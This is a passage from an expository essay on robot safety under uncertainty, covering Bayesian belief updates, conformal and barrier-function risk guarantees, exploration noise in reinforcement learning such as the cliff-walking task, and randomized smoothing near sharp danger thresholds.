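b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a)·b(s) / P(o).

The sum uses the dynamics to turn the old belief into a prediction of the next state. Multiplying by O(o | s′) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

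Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, simulate a robot that can find out where it is only by bumping into walls, with a bumper that gives the wrong reading 1% of the time. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% probability that it is touching a wall. If the bumper signals contact, the probability rises to

0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%,

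and if the bumper stays silent, it falls to about 0.1%.

### Why assessed risk is smooth in the belief

Now take a robot that is about to drill into a street. A gas main starts at a sharp line. Drilling anywhere beyond the line causes an explosion, and drilling anywhere before it is safe. Let c(s) be 1 if drilling at position s is catastrophic and 0 if it is safe. The assessed risk of drilling is the belief-weighted sum of these outcomes,

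r(b) = Σ_s b(s)·c(s) = b(U),

where U is the set of catastrophic positions and b(U) is the probability that the belief gives to it.

The total variation distance between two beliefs, TV(b, b′), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. U is one such set, so

|r(b) − r(b′)| = |b(U) − b′(U)| ≤ TV(b, b′).

Assessed risk therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if we measure distance between beliefs in this way. The argument doesn't use the shape of U, so the bound would be the same for a thousand pipes scattered under the street.

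Suppose the robot estimates that it is 0.5 m from the line, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2 m. The line is 2.5 standard deviations away, so the assessed risk is Φ(−2.5), or about 0.6%. If the estimate moves 1 cm closer with the same error, the total variation distance between the old and new beliefs is about 0.02, so the risk can rise by at most 2 percentage points, and in this case it rises by 0.09 percentage points.

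The bound is useful for approximate beliefs. If a computer's belief is within 0.01 of the one that exact calculation would give, its assessed risk is off by at most 1 percentage point. (For a risk of 0.6%, that is still a large error.)

The bound doesn't help with the true position. The robot is on one side of the line or the other, and drilling there is either safe or catastrophic. If we write the truth as a belief that puts all its probability on the actual position, its total variation distance from any smoothly spread belief is 1, so the bound allows the assessed risk and the actual outcome to differ as much as possible.

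### Close in distance, far apart in risk

Total variation distance also does not depend on how far apart two positions are. Suppose one robot is certain it is 1 mm before the line, and another is certain it is 1 mm beyond it. The two positions are only 2 mm apart, but the total variation distance between the beliefs is 1, and so is the difference in risk.

With less certain robots, the difference depends on the size of the error:

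| Standard deviation of the error | Risk, estimate 1 mm before the line | Risk, estimate 1 mm beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 mm | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| 10 mm | 46% | 54% |
| 1 mm | 16% | 84% |
| 0.1 mm | practically 0 | practically 100% |

A better sensor makes the assessed risk change faster per millimetre, just as a better map did for the walker. So anyone who states a Lipschitz constant per metre for the assessed risk must also state how uncertain the robot will be.

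A risk that varies smoothly with the belief can still change abruptly over time, because one observation can move the belief a long way. If touching the wall were the danger, a single bumper reading would make the robot's assessed risk jump from 10% to 92% or drop to 0.1%. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of the readings, is still 10%. The robot can therefore expect a measurement to move its assessed risk closer to 0 or 1, but not to lower it on average.

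### Sensor noise and a fixed sensor offset

The drilling robot could stand still and measure its position again. Whether this helps depends on where the 0.2 m error comes from. If each reading contains fresh, independent noise, the average of n readings has an error of 0.2/√n. If the sensor instead has a fixed offset, perhaps because someone mounted it slightly crooked, every reading is wrong by the same amount and so is the average. With both, the standard deviation of the error is

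s_n = √(s_offset² + s_noise²/n).

Suppose the average reading stays at 0.5 m however often the robot measures:

| Readings | Risk with 0.2 m noise only | Risk with 0.12 m noise and 0.16 m offset | Risk with 0.2 m offset only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.00003% | 0.17% | 0.62% |
| 16 | practically 0 | 0.11% | 0.62% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.09% | 0.62% |

Treating an offset as noise is dangerous. After 100 readings, a robot that does so will calculate that its error is only 2 cm and that the line is 25 standard deviations away. It will then assess its risk as practically zero, although the correct figure is still 0.62%. If a thousand robots with different offsets all made this mistake, about six would drill into the main.

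A single comparison with a landmark at a known position can reveal the offset, which more readings from the same sensor can't do. To use the comparison, the robot has to include the offset in its hidden state as a quantity that never changes. Its belief then covers pairs of positions and offsets, so it can infer the offset with the ordinary update.

### An unknown world as a hidden state

The same device works for a whole environment. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) applied it to agents that train in a limited number of situations and then have to act in new ones. They called the result, which builds on older Bayesian work, an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, one environment M is drawn from the agent's posterior, its distribution over environments after training, and M stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair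 (M, s), where s is the ordinary state, and the agent sees only s. M is hidden even if every possible environment is deterministic and the agent can see everything in it. In the still-day walker's case, M is the position of the edge.

In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent has to keep guessing the label of a picture until it gets it right, and loses 1 for every wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to pick the most likely label and repeat it forever. The policy that does best on average tries the next most likely label after each failure. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy can include actions that are not best in any of the possible environments. Hiring a surveyor, for example, would be a waste of money for anyone who knew where the edge was, but it can be the best choice for someone who doesn't know.

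The central result on epistemic POMDPs is that an agent's performance in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected performance in the real environment, if the real environment is drawn from the prior. The guarantee therefore holds only on average over the prior. Catastrophes add a further difficulty, because an agent can learn by elimination only if it survives its wrong guesses.

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, use a belief about a fixed unknown to control a robot arm. The arm has to push a box into a slot with 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, but the camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. For each plan, the controller computes the average safety margin in the worst 1 − β of cases and requires it to be at least zero. The plan is then safe with probability at least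 β, because if more than 1 − β of the cases were unsafe, the worst 1 − β would all have negative margins, and so would their average.

The probability here averages over the controller's current belief about the slot and over random disturbances to the motion. The controller replans at every step, and Enwerem and colleagues add up the risks to get a bound of 1 − T(1 − β) for T plans. At β = 0.9, the bound reaches zero after ten plans. That is probably far too pessimistic for a fixed slot, since one wrong estimate of its position would cause most of the failures.

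They ran 11 simulated trials at each setting. The box hit its surroundings in three trials at β = 0.5 and in none at 0.9 or 0.95, and successful insertions rose from six to eight and then nine. With no contact in 11 trials, the 95% upper bound on the contact rate is still 24%. The simulated controller only approximates the one in the theorem, because it represented the slot with 16 samples per plan. At β = 0.95, the "worst 5%" was therefore a single sample. The method also assumes independent observation noise, so a camera with a fixed offset could mislead it in the same way that the drilling robot was misled.

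### Barrier functions on beliefs

A control barrier function keeps a system from crossing a boundary by limiting how fast it may approach. The function h(x) is positive in the safe region and zero on its boundary, and the controller accepts only commands under which h falls at a rate of at most γ·h. If γ = 1 per second and h is the distance to the boundary, a robot 2 m away may approach at up to 2 m/s, while one 10 cm away may approach at only 10 cm/s.

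This requires knowing x. A belief control barrier function applies the same idea to a belief, which the robot usually stores as particles, thousands of sample states that together represent the distribution. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, describe an obstacle to doing this directly. The natural measure of risk is the number of particles in the unsafe region, but this number jumps whenever a particle crosses the edge, so it has no rate of change for the controller to limit. They therefore rank the particles by their safety margins. If the risk limit allows k unsafe particles, the controller keeps the margin of particle k + 1, counting from the worst, above zero. That margin changes continuously as the robot and the particles move. (They also smooth it slightly.)

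A new measurement can still make the belief jump, as when an object comes out from behind a corner. No command can undo that jump, so Han and colleagues leave a margin. If the limit on risk is 5%, the controller aims for 1% between measurements. The expected number of objects in the unsafe region is then at most about 0.01 before a measurement, and the measurement can add 0.04 without pushing the risk above 5%. Their controller doesn't guarantee that the risk returns to 1% before the next measurement.

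The risk limit applies to each moment separately. The risk is averaged over the objects' possible positions and number according to the robot's belief, which treats the objects as independent. In 100 simulations where a robot had to keep sight of moving objects, it never lost an object with a 1% risk limit, and it lost at least one object in five runs with a 20% limit. Controllers that replaced the belief with a single best guess for each object failed in 49 or 31 runs, depending on the type of guess. This suggests that the spread of the belief contains useful information. The effect of using a belief that differs from the correct one is left for later work.

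A 1% limit at every moment says little about a whole run, because different states could be unsafe at different moments. Vahs and colleagues extend the guarantee to stretches of time. For each particle, their controller records the lowest safety margin since the last measurement. If there are N particles and the allowed risk is δ, it keeps the safest ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ of them out of the unsafe region throughout the interval. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

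The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the true state is one more independent draw from the same belief as the particles, its lowest margin is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 margins. It therefore ranks among the safest ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the risk in each interval between measurements is at most δ, the paper gives a lower bound of (1 − δ)^M on the probability of staying safe through M intervals. The proof assumes that, once we know the state was safe at the start of an interval, its earlier safety makes no difference. Without that assumption, adding up the risks still gives a bound of 1 − Mδ. With δ = 1% and five measurements a second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so the two bounds are 61% and 50%. To guarantee a 99% probability of safety for the whole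 run by the first bound, δ would have to be 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02%, which corrects a slip in the paper's formula for δ. At that δ, the method would need about 5,000 particles.

These probabilities average over hidden states drawn from the belief and over the random motion that follows. They rest on several assumptions:

- The particles are independent draws from the true belief, which is only approximately right for a finite number of particles. The starting distribution and the sensor model must also be correct.
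- The barrier function would keep the system safe if the state were known, and a command that satisfies all the constraints always exists.
- A measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests.

The safety filter was tested in several environments, with 100 simulations in each and random starting positions. In one, the robot moves along a line with a forbidden region at the end, and its sensor is most accurate at the edge of that region. Without the filter, a controller that went to the edge to find out the robot's position stayed safe in only 3 runs. With the filter, it stayed safe in all 100 and reached its goal in 99. In a second environment, the filter raised the number of safe runs from 41 to 98.

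In the bumper environment they had to allow a 10% risk per interval, because otherwise the robot would not have moved. Over 50 intervals, this would guarantee only a 0.5% chance of staying safe, but 87% to 97% of the runs were safe, depending on the settings. They also tested the method on a floating platform that imitates a spacecraft, but they only showed individual successful runs and did not measure a failure rate.

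### Error bounds from past runs

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use conformal prediction, applied to whole runs, instead of particles. Their method takes any estimator of the state and measures how wrong its estimates have been, so it doesn't need a correct belief.

They simulated 500 calibration runs in which the true state was known. For each run they recorded the largest distance between the estimated and true states at any sampling time, and they took the 476th smallest of these distances as the bound. If the next run is exchangeable with these 500, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 476/501, or 95%.

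The error bound was about 0.07 in a test with circular obstacles of radius 2. The controller enlarges each obstacle by this amount, plus a little more because the error grows between samples. It then uses a control barrier-value function, which combines a barrier function with a calculation of the worst effect the disturbances could have. If the estimated state stays clear of the enlarged obstacles, the true state stays clear of the real ones. The system is therefore safe for the whole five-second run with a probability of at least 95%.

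The guarantee's 95% probability is an average over the calibration runs and the new run together. As long as the error stays within its bound, the system is safe against every disturbance of the allowed size. The method assumes that the limits on disturbances and on the growth of the error are correct, that the estimator behaves as modelled, and that full-state data exist for calibration. Jahanshahi and Chen tested it only in simulation, and they report a safety rate above 95% without giving the exact figure.

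Taking the largest error in each run makes the bound cover the whole run. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans paths for a robot that balances on a ball, calibrates each future time step separately, so each bound holds only for its own step. To cover 20 steps with a total risk of 5%, one would have to calibrate each step at a risk of 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration runs and makes the safety distances larger.

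An engineer collects the calibration runs once and uses the same bound in every later run, so an unlucky set affects them all, and the bound's true coverage is fixed but unknown. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that, for a fixed calibration set, the coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 500 runs and the 476th smallest error as the bound, the distribution's mean is 95% and its standard deviation is about 1 percentage point, so the engineer's actual long-run coverage is probably between 93% and 97%.

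*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) handles this by guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − β over calibration sets, coverage in later use is at least 1 − δ. To do so, it raises the quantile level by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N calibration runs. For 95% coverage with 99% confidence, this formula requires at least 922 runs.

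### Frequencies over runs and this run

One objection is that all these guarantees are frequencies over many runs, whereas the robot beside the gas main is in one particular run. Jahanshahi and Chen say that their bound is not conditional on a particular state or trajectory, and *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) says the same of all its probabilities.

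The difference can be large. The driver who sees ice, for example, should not rely on the average over all emergency stops. Similarly, a fleet of robots can be safe in 95% of runs even though the few robots with a bad sensor offset fail every time.

The usual reply is that a correct belief is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.6% happen 0.6% of the time. Suppose the states really come from the prior and the observations really follow the sensor model. Then, by Bayes' rule, the assessed risk equals the share of runs with exactly the same observations in which the drill is beyond the line. So among all runs with an assessed risk of 0.6%, the drill is beyond the line in 0.6%. The assessed risk is based on everything the robot has observed in this run, including any sign that conditions are worse than usual. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems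 via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly adapts barrier functions to the sequence of observations a system has produced so far.

I think this answers part of the objection. It shows why the number is relevant to this run, but not that the number is a property of the run. If we grouped the runs by true position as well as by observations, the risk in each group would be 0 or 1. Whether real states "come from the prior" is a question about a population of cases, like the questions that came up for objective chance.

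Conformal guarantees need a similar match between past and future. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), these guarantees do not strictly hold once a robot is in use, because of sensor drift, hardware wear and changes in the operator's behaviour. A constant offset need not be a problem if the engineer calibrates and uses the same robot, since the offset is in all the recorded errors and the bound allows for it. But if the engineer calibrates one robot and sends out another with a different offset, the new run isn't exchangeable with the old ones and the 95% guarantee no longer follows.

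Beliefs can also fail because they leave out a quantity that safety depends on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, point out that two histories can give the same reward prediction but differ in something that matters for a safe choice. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The safety filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when its model had learned from both an ordinary and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials when the model had learned from the ordinary camera alone.

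In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. With a touch sensor added, the model did so for only one movement. The camera-only model's low risk estimates were not calibrated for full bottles.

An ordinary accuracy score would have largely hidden how little the camera image reveals about whether the wax is too hot. A simple classifier judged this correctly 87% of the time from the camera image alone and 97% of the time from the infrared image. But most of the wax in the data was not too hot, so a high score was easy to get. Kim and colleagues instead measured uncertainty, and estimated that the camera image removed 22% of the uncertainty about overheating and the infrared image removed 80%.

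## Randomness that the agent adds itself

The robots in the last section dealt with noise from their sensors and surroundings. An agent can also add randomness itself by leaving part of each action to chance. This is standard in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error. They do it because an agent that always did what currently looked best would rarely find out about the alternatives.

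Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes adding zero-mean noise to the action a fixed rule prescribes. If the agent draws new noise at every step, this is renewed randomness, and it can give a smooth risk curve even in a deterministic world with a sharp threshold.

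### How smooth the noise makes things

Let f(x) be any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the outcome at position x, with 1 for a fall and 0 for safety. An agent aims at x but ends up at x + δ, where δ is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. Its risk is the average

g(x) = E[f(x + δ)].

Computer scientists call this kind of averaging randomised smoothing. A result known as Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) uses in a method for testing image classifiers, gives the slope of g without needing any slope of f:

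∇g(x) = E[δ·f(x + δ)] / σ².

To find the steepest possible slope in one direction, look at the component of the noise in that direction, δ₁. The formula averages δ₁ after multiplying each value by a number between 0 and 1. The average is largest if f is 1 wherever δ₁ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, so

slope ≤ E[max(δ₁, 0)] / σ² = (σ/√(2π)) / σ² = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

The risk curve reaches this limit when x is exactly on the edge of a straight cliff that separates safe places from fatal ones. No other arrangement of safe and fatal places gives a steeper curve, in any number of dimensions.

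*GREAT Score* states a bound twice as large, 0.8/σ, which one gets by averaging the absolute value of δ₁ instead. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) gives the tighter 0.4/σ. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023) proves a version for any bounded function, with a bound proportional to the function's largest absolute value. For values between 0 and 1 this also gives 0.8/σ, but subtracting ½ from f first halves the largest absolute value without changing any slope, which lowers the bound to 0.4/σ.

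### Where the danger goes

If an agent aims at a point a distance d inside the safe side of a straight edge, the noise raises its risk from zero to Φ(−d/σ), the same formula as for the walker in the wind. An agent that aims a distance d beyond the edge now survives with that same probability. Added up over all positions, the noise adds 0.4σ of risk on the safe side and removes the same amount on the fatal side. But an agent that knows where the edge is will aim at the safe side, so for that agent the noise only adds risk.

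A smoother curve also puts more ground off limits. To keep the risk of a step below one in a million, the agent has to stay 4.75σ from the edge:

| Noise σ | Steepest slope, per metre | Distance needed for a one-in-a-million risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no finite bound | any distance above 0 |
| 0.1 m | 4 | 0.48 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.8 | 2.4 m |
| 2 m | 0.2 | 9.5 m |

Halving the Lipschitz constant doubles the width of the dangerous strip.

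### The cliff-walking task

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates the effect with a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every move and 100 points for stepping into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. A fall is therefore heavily penalized but not irreversible, so the agent can learn from it.

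The shortest route is one square up, eleven to the right along the edge and one down, for a total of 13 moves. The agent explores with ε = 0.1, so it chooses one of the four directions at random on 10% of its moves. On a square beside the cliff, one of the four is fatal, which gives a 2.5% chance of falling per move. This route has eleven such squares, including the start, where moving right is fatal. The chance of falling on one crossing is about 1 − 0.975¹¹, or 24%, if we ignore the detours that other random moves cause. Once the agent stops exploring, the chance is zero, because nothing else in this world is random.

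Sutton and Barto use the task to compare two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate Q(S, A) of the total reward to expect after taking action A in state S. When the agent receives reward R and arrives in state S′, they move the estimate some way towards a target:

- Q-learning uses R + max Q(S′, a), where the maximum is over all actions a.
- Sarsa uses R + Q(S′, A′), where A′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

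Q-learning's target is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, so the random missteps don't lower its estimates for the edge path. With Sarsa, A′ is sometimes the random step over the cliff, so the estimates for squares beside the cliff include the penalty for falling. On average, this risk lowers the return by about 2.5 points per square, or 25 for the whole edge, while the route along the top row takes only four extra moves. Sarsa therefore learns the longer path, while Q-learning learns the edge path.

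In Sutton and Barto's graph, the reward per episode settles at roughly −25 for Sarsa and −50 for Q-learning. An agent on the edge path falls about once every three episodes, so it loses an average of 32 points per episode to falls and about 17 more to its moves, which is close to the Q-learning figure. With exploration switched off, the order reverses, and the edge path scores −13 while the top row scores −17.

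More exploration makes this worse. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) ran Q-learning in a similar world at ε = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and rewards fell as ε rose because the agent went over the cliff more often.

How far Sarsa stays from the edge depends on the penalty for a fall, and the algorithm sets no limit on the probability of falling. A detour one row further up takes two extra moves. If ε is below about 0.8%, the expected penalty from falling is smaller than the penalty for those two moves, so the edge path is best even for an agent that allows for its own random moves. Just below that threshold, the agent would save two moves per crossing but fall in about 2% of crossings.

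The caution also disappears if the agent gradually explores less. Sutton and Barto note that both algorithms then end up on the edge path. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that for Sarsa to do this, the agent must keep trying every action in every state forever, while its choices become purely greedy in the limit. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared several relatives of Q-learning on the task and found almost no difference in long-run returns when exploration declined with the number of visits.

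Even when the agent explores, the risk in this grid doesn't change smoothly from one square to the next. A random move covers one square, so the chance that the next move is fatal drops from 2.5% beside the cliff to zero one row further up. The 0.4/σ bound applies to normal noise, not to every kind of randomness.

### Noise that helps an optimiser

Roboticists add noise for a different reason. Many planning programs improve a plan by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in the commands would change the result. This works badly when a robot has to touch things. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (Suh, Pang and Tedrake, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should push a box. Any command that stops short of the box leaves it where it is, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate that the robot should move closer.

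If the program adds noise to the command, some of the samples hit the box. The average position of the box then depends on the command even before contact, and the gradient of that average points towards pushing. Suh and colleagues call this averaged gradient a bundled gradient. They tested it on two tasks, pushing an object and tipping a box, with the robot initially not touching anything. Optimization with the exact gradient made no progress, while optimization with bundled gradients, using 100 samples, found solutions to both tasks.

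At a real jump, averaging the slopes at random samples gives the wrong result. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump itself, and a random sample practically never lands exactly there, so the average is zero however many samples the program takes. Suh and colleagues prove that this average leaves out the size of the jump multiplied by the density of the noise. At the edge of a cliff, with 0.5 m of noise, the average would be 0 instead of 0.8 per metre, and the program would get no warning. Comparing outcomes at nearby points avoids the problem, because some samples go over the simulated cliff and the program can count them.

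*Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (Le Lidec, Schramm and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to optimal control, which looks for the best sequence of commands for a task. The method adds noise only to the commands, so it explores only states that the robot could reach. The paper also shows that policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, estimate their gradients in essentially the same way, which may explain why they handle contact so well. A shorter paper, *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (Le Lidec, Montaut and colleagues, 2022), describes a four-legged robot that had to lift one foot. The classical method only bent the leg and left the foot on the ground, but the smoothed method lifted it.

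Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation to run, jump, fight and dance. Making the simulated ground softer is one way to get smooth gradients, and they tested how this affects the robot's performance in a second simulator. The robot fell in all 20 runs after training on the softest ground, in 16 after training on ground of medium stiffness, and in none after training on the stiffest.

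Stiff ground, however, makes the gradients erratic. Whenever the ground pushed back with more than 400 newtons, Aditya and colleagues simulated ten copies of the robot with the foot displaced by about a centimetre and averaged the results. This smoothed the learning signal while keeping the physics stiff. The policies then worked on a real humanoid without further training. The robot that learned on softer ground fell because that ground was too forgiving, so a smooth model is not necessarily safe.

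### Turning the noise down

A program that follows smoothed gradients finds the best plan for the smoothed problem, not for the original one. Suh and colleagues introduce this bias on purpose, because smoothing gives the program information from beyond its immediate surroundings. They then remove the bias by shrinking the noise as the plan improves. Le Lidec and colleagues automatically adjust how fast the noise shrinks. If it shrinks too fast, the method performs no better than one without smoothing, and if it shrinks too slowly, the program takes longer than necessary.

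At a cliff, the bias is also a safety margin. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every metre between its path and the edge and 100 points for a fall. Without noise, the best path runs as close to the edge as possible. With noise, the program minimises

d + 100·Φ(−d/σ),

which gives these distances:

| Noise in training | Best distance | Risk with the noise on | If the noise is off and the real edge is 5 cm closer |
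| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 2.7 m | 0.33% | Safe |
| 0.1 m | 35 cm | 0.027% | Safe |
| 0.01 m | 4.1 cm | 0.002% | Falls |

Further down the table, the risk figures improve but the margin shrinks. If the noise goes all the way to zero, the program recovers the original problem exactly, as its designers intended, including the sharp threshold and a path along the edge. The finished robot keeps none of the smoothness that helped the program find a plan.

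### Does the smoothness make a system safer?

A designer can get the Lipschitz constant that safe exploration needs by adding noise to an agent's actions. Unlike the smoothness of assessed risk, this bound doesn't depend on anybody's ignorance. But it applies only to the risk of the noisy agent, and engineers often switch the noise off before they put a system to use. Montenegro and colleagues call this common practice and explain that random controllers tend to fall short on robustness, safety and traceability.

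Switching off the noise can change the risk in either direction. At 1 m from a cliff with 0.5 m of noise, the risk drops from 2.3% to zero. But if the danger is a buried trigger 2 cm wide and the robot aims straight at it, switching off the noise raises the probability of stepping on it from 1.6% to 100%. With the noise on, the plan would pass a 2% limit on risk.

Montenegro and colleagues connect the two versions mathematically, but they assume that the reward and the probabilities of the next state change gradually with the action. A sharp threshold violates this assumption. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by adding limits on expected costs. Its method also switches the noise off at the end and needs assumptions about how gradually the results change.

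In image recognition, Delattre and colleagues distinguish a base classifier from the smoothed version built on it. The guarantee that small changes to an image won't change the answer applies to the smoothed version. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer, so a wrong answer on one copy does no harm. A robot on a cliff can't take a majority vote, because each random draw is a step it actually takes.

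Noise in the actions also doesn't smooth thresholds that the actions don't affect. In the earlier example of two drugs, drug A is right for patients whose blood level is below θ, drug B is right for those above it, and the wrong drug always kills. If a doctor gives drug A 90% of the time and drug B otherwise, the risk is 10% for patients below θ and 90% for patients above it, so it still jumps by 80 percentage points at θ. If the doctor always gave drug A, the jump would be 100 points, but no patient below θ would die.

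The risk also depends on how often the agent draws the noise. Montenegro and colleagues compare noise in the actions, which is new at every step, with noise in the parameters of the rule that picks the actions, which the agent draws once at the start of a run and which leaves its behaviour with no further randomness. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps at 1 m from an edge with a sideways error of 0.25 m. If the error is new at every step, the risk over the run is about 3%. If the robot draws one error and keeps it, the risk is 0.003%. The risk curve for a single step, and therefore its Lipschitz constant, is the same in both cases. If an engineer draws the parameters once and installs them in every robot, the noise becomes a fixed unknown that the whole fleet shares.

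Most agents get their noise from a pseudo-random generator, so an opponent who knows the seed can predict each random move and wait for a bad one. A guarantee that averages over the agent's draws therefore protects the agent only against opponents who can't predict those draws. A physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, would avoid this problem, but the noise would still make safe places dangerous.

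### The best case for added noise

Added noise is most useful where a fall does no lasting harm, as in a simulator. It can help an agent find things it would otherwise miss. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a world with a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one elsewhere. Some exploration keeps the agent in that world from settling for the small one.

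Training with noise can also leave a safety margin that remains after the noise is gone, provided that the designer keeps the noise constant and switches it off only at the end. A Sarsa agent that trained this way at ε = 0.1 would take the top row of the grid without ever falling, and one accidental step down would not kill it. The robot in the table that trained with 1 m of noise would keep 2.7 m from the edge and survive an error of 5 cm, or even 2 m, in the simulator's map. I think this is the best argument for noise as a safety measure, although the robot's distance from the edge protects it in use, rather than a smooth risk curve. The simulator also has to contain the cliff in roughly the right place.

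If an agent has to explore in the real world, the designer can restrict which actions the noise can produce. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) passes the random disturbance through an optimisation problem with safety constraints, so the agent samples only actions inside a safe set. Exploration then adds no risk as long as the set really is safe. But the designer has to know the safe set beforehand, and the method can need considerably more computation than a deterministic policy.

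Noise can also keep copies of a system from all failing together. Suppose 1,000 robots use the same map to stop 1 m from an edge, and the map's error in the edge's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The probability that every robot falls is 2.3%. If each robot adds independent noise with the same standard deviation to its stopping point, that probability drops below one in a million. However, the expected number of falls rises from 23 to 79, and the probability of losing at least one robot rises to nearly 90%. Adding noise is therefore worthwhile only if losing some robots is bearable but losing all of them is not. A planner could also get much the same protection without randomness by assigning the robots different stopping distances.

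## What risk that is smooth only through ignorance says about a sharp threshold

When an agent adds noise to its actions, the noise creates a real chance of falling that varies smoothly with position. On the still day there is no noise, so the walker's risk curve is smooth only because the map is unreliable. The first section left open whether, in that case, a place next to a safe one is still nearly as safe.

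Suppose the map error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, as before, and the walker is standing, alive, 1 m from the edge as drawn. The next step goes 1 cm closer. Someone could argue that it is nearly safe as follows:

1. The walker's assessed risk is a Lipschitz function of position, with L about 0.8 per metre.
2. The new place is 1 cm from a place that the walker knows to be safe.
3. So the assessed risk at the new place is at most about 0.8%.
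4. So the new place really is nearly safe.

The first three steps of the argument are correct, but the fourth doesn't follow. The assessed risk is only 0.11%, because the steepest part of the curve is elsewhere. The edge runs through that centimetre in about one in 900 of the worlds that the walker considers possible. Stepping there is fatal in those worlds and safe in all the others, so the risk isn't 0.11% in any of them.

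Write c_w(x) for the outcome at position x in world w, with 1 for a fall and 0 for safety. The first step limits an average over worlds,

|E[c_w(x)] − E[c_w(x′)]| ≤ L·|x − x′|,

while the fourth needs

|c_w(x) − c_w(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|

in the world where the walker actually is. If the second inequality held in every world, the first would follow, but the reverse is not true. With a sharp edge the second inequality fails in every single world, however large L is, because each world has two points on either side of its edge that are as close together as we like. The average is smooth only because the edge is in a different place in each world.

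The walker can conclude that the next centimetre is probably safe (99.89%). Readers can easily misread "probably safe" as a claim about the cliff. Plaut and colleagues use similar words to introduce local generalization, but their formal assumption is about a single world.

### Why assessed risk may be enough

The best defence of the argument is to drop the fourth step as unnecessary. Suppose a fall counts as a loss of 1 and the better view from the extra centimetre as a gain of 0.01. The expected loss from moving is 0.0011, which is smaller, so the move is worthwhile. If the walker can't learn more about the edge before deciding, no further fact about it can help with the choice.

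A surveyor could replace the 0.11% with 0 or 1, but that doesn't affect this decision. Dawid (2014) explains in *On Individual Risk* that if an expert started with your beliefs and has since learned more, your expectation of the expert's probability must equal your current probability. Merely knowing that such an expert exists is therefore no reason to change your odds.

Dawid also describes how to test whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the assessed risks match real frequencies. Comparing overall frequencies is a weak test. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes, but fails if we check only the odd-numbered days. Dawid's strongest test lets the examiner select cases using any information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts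 must agree in the long run.

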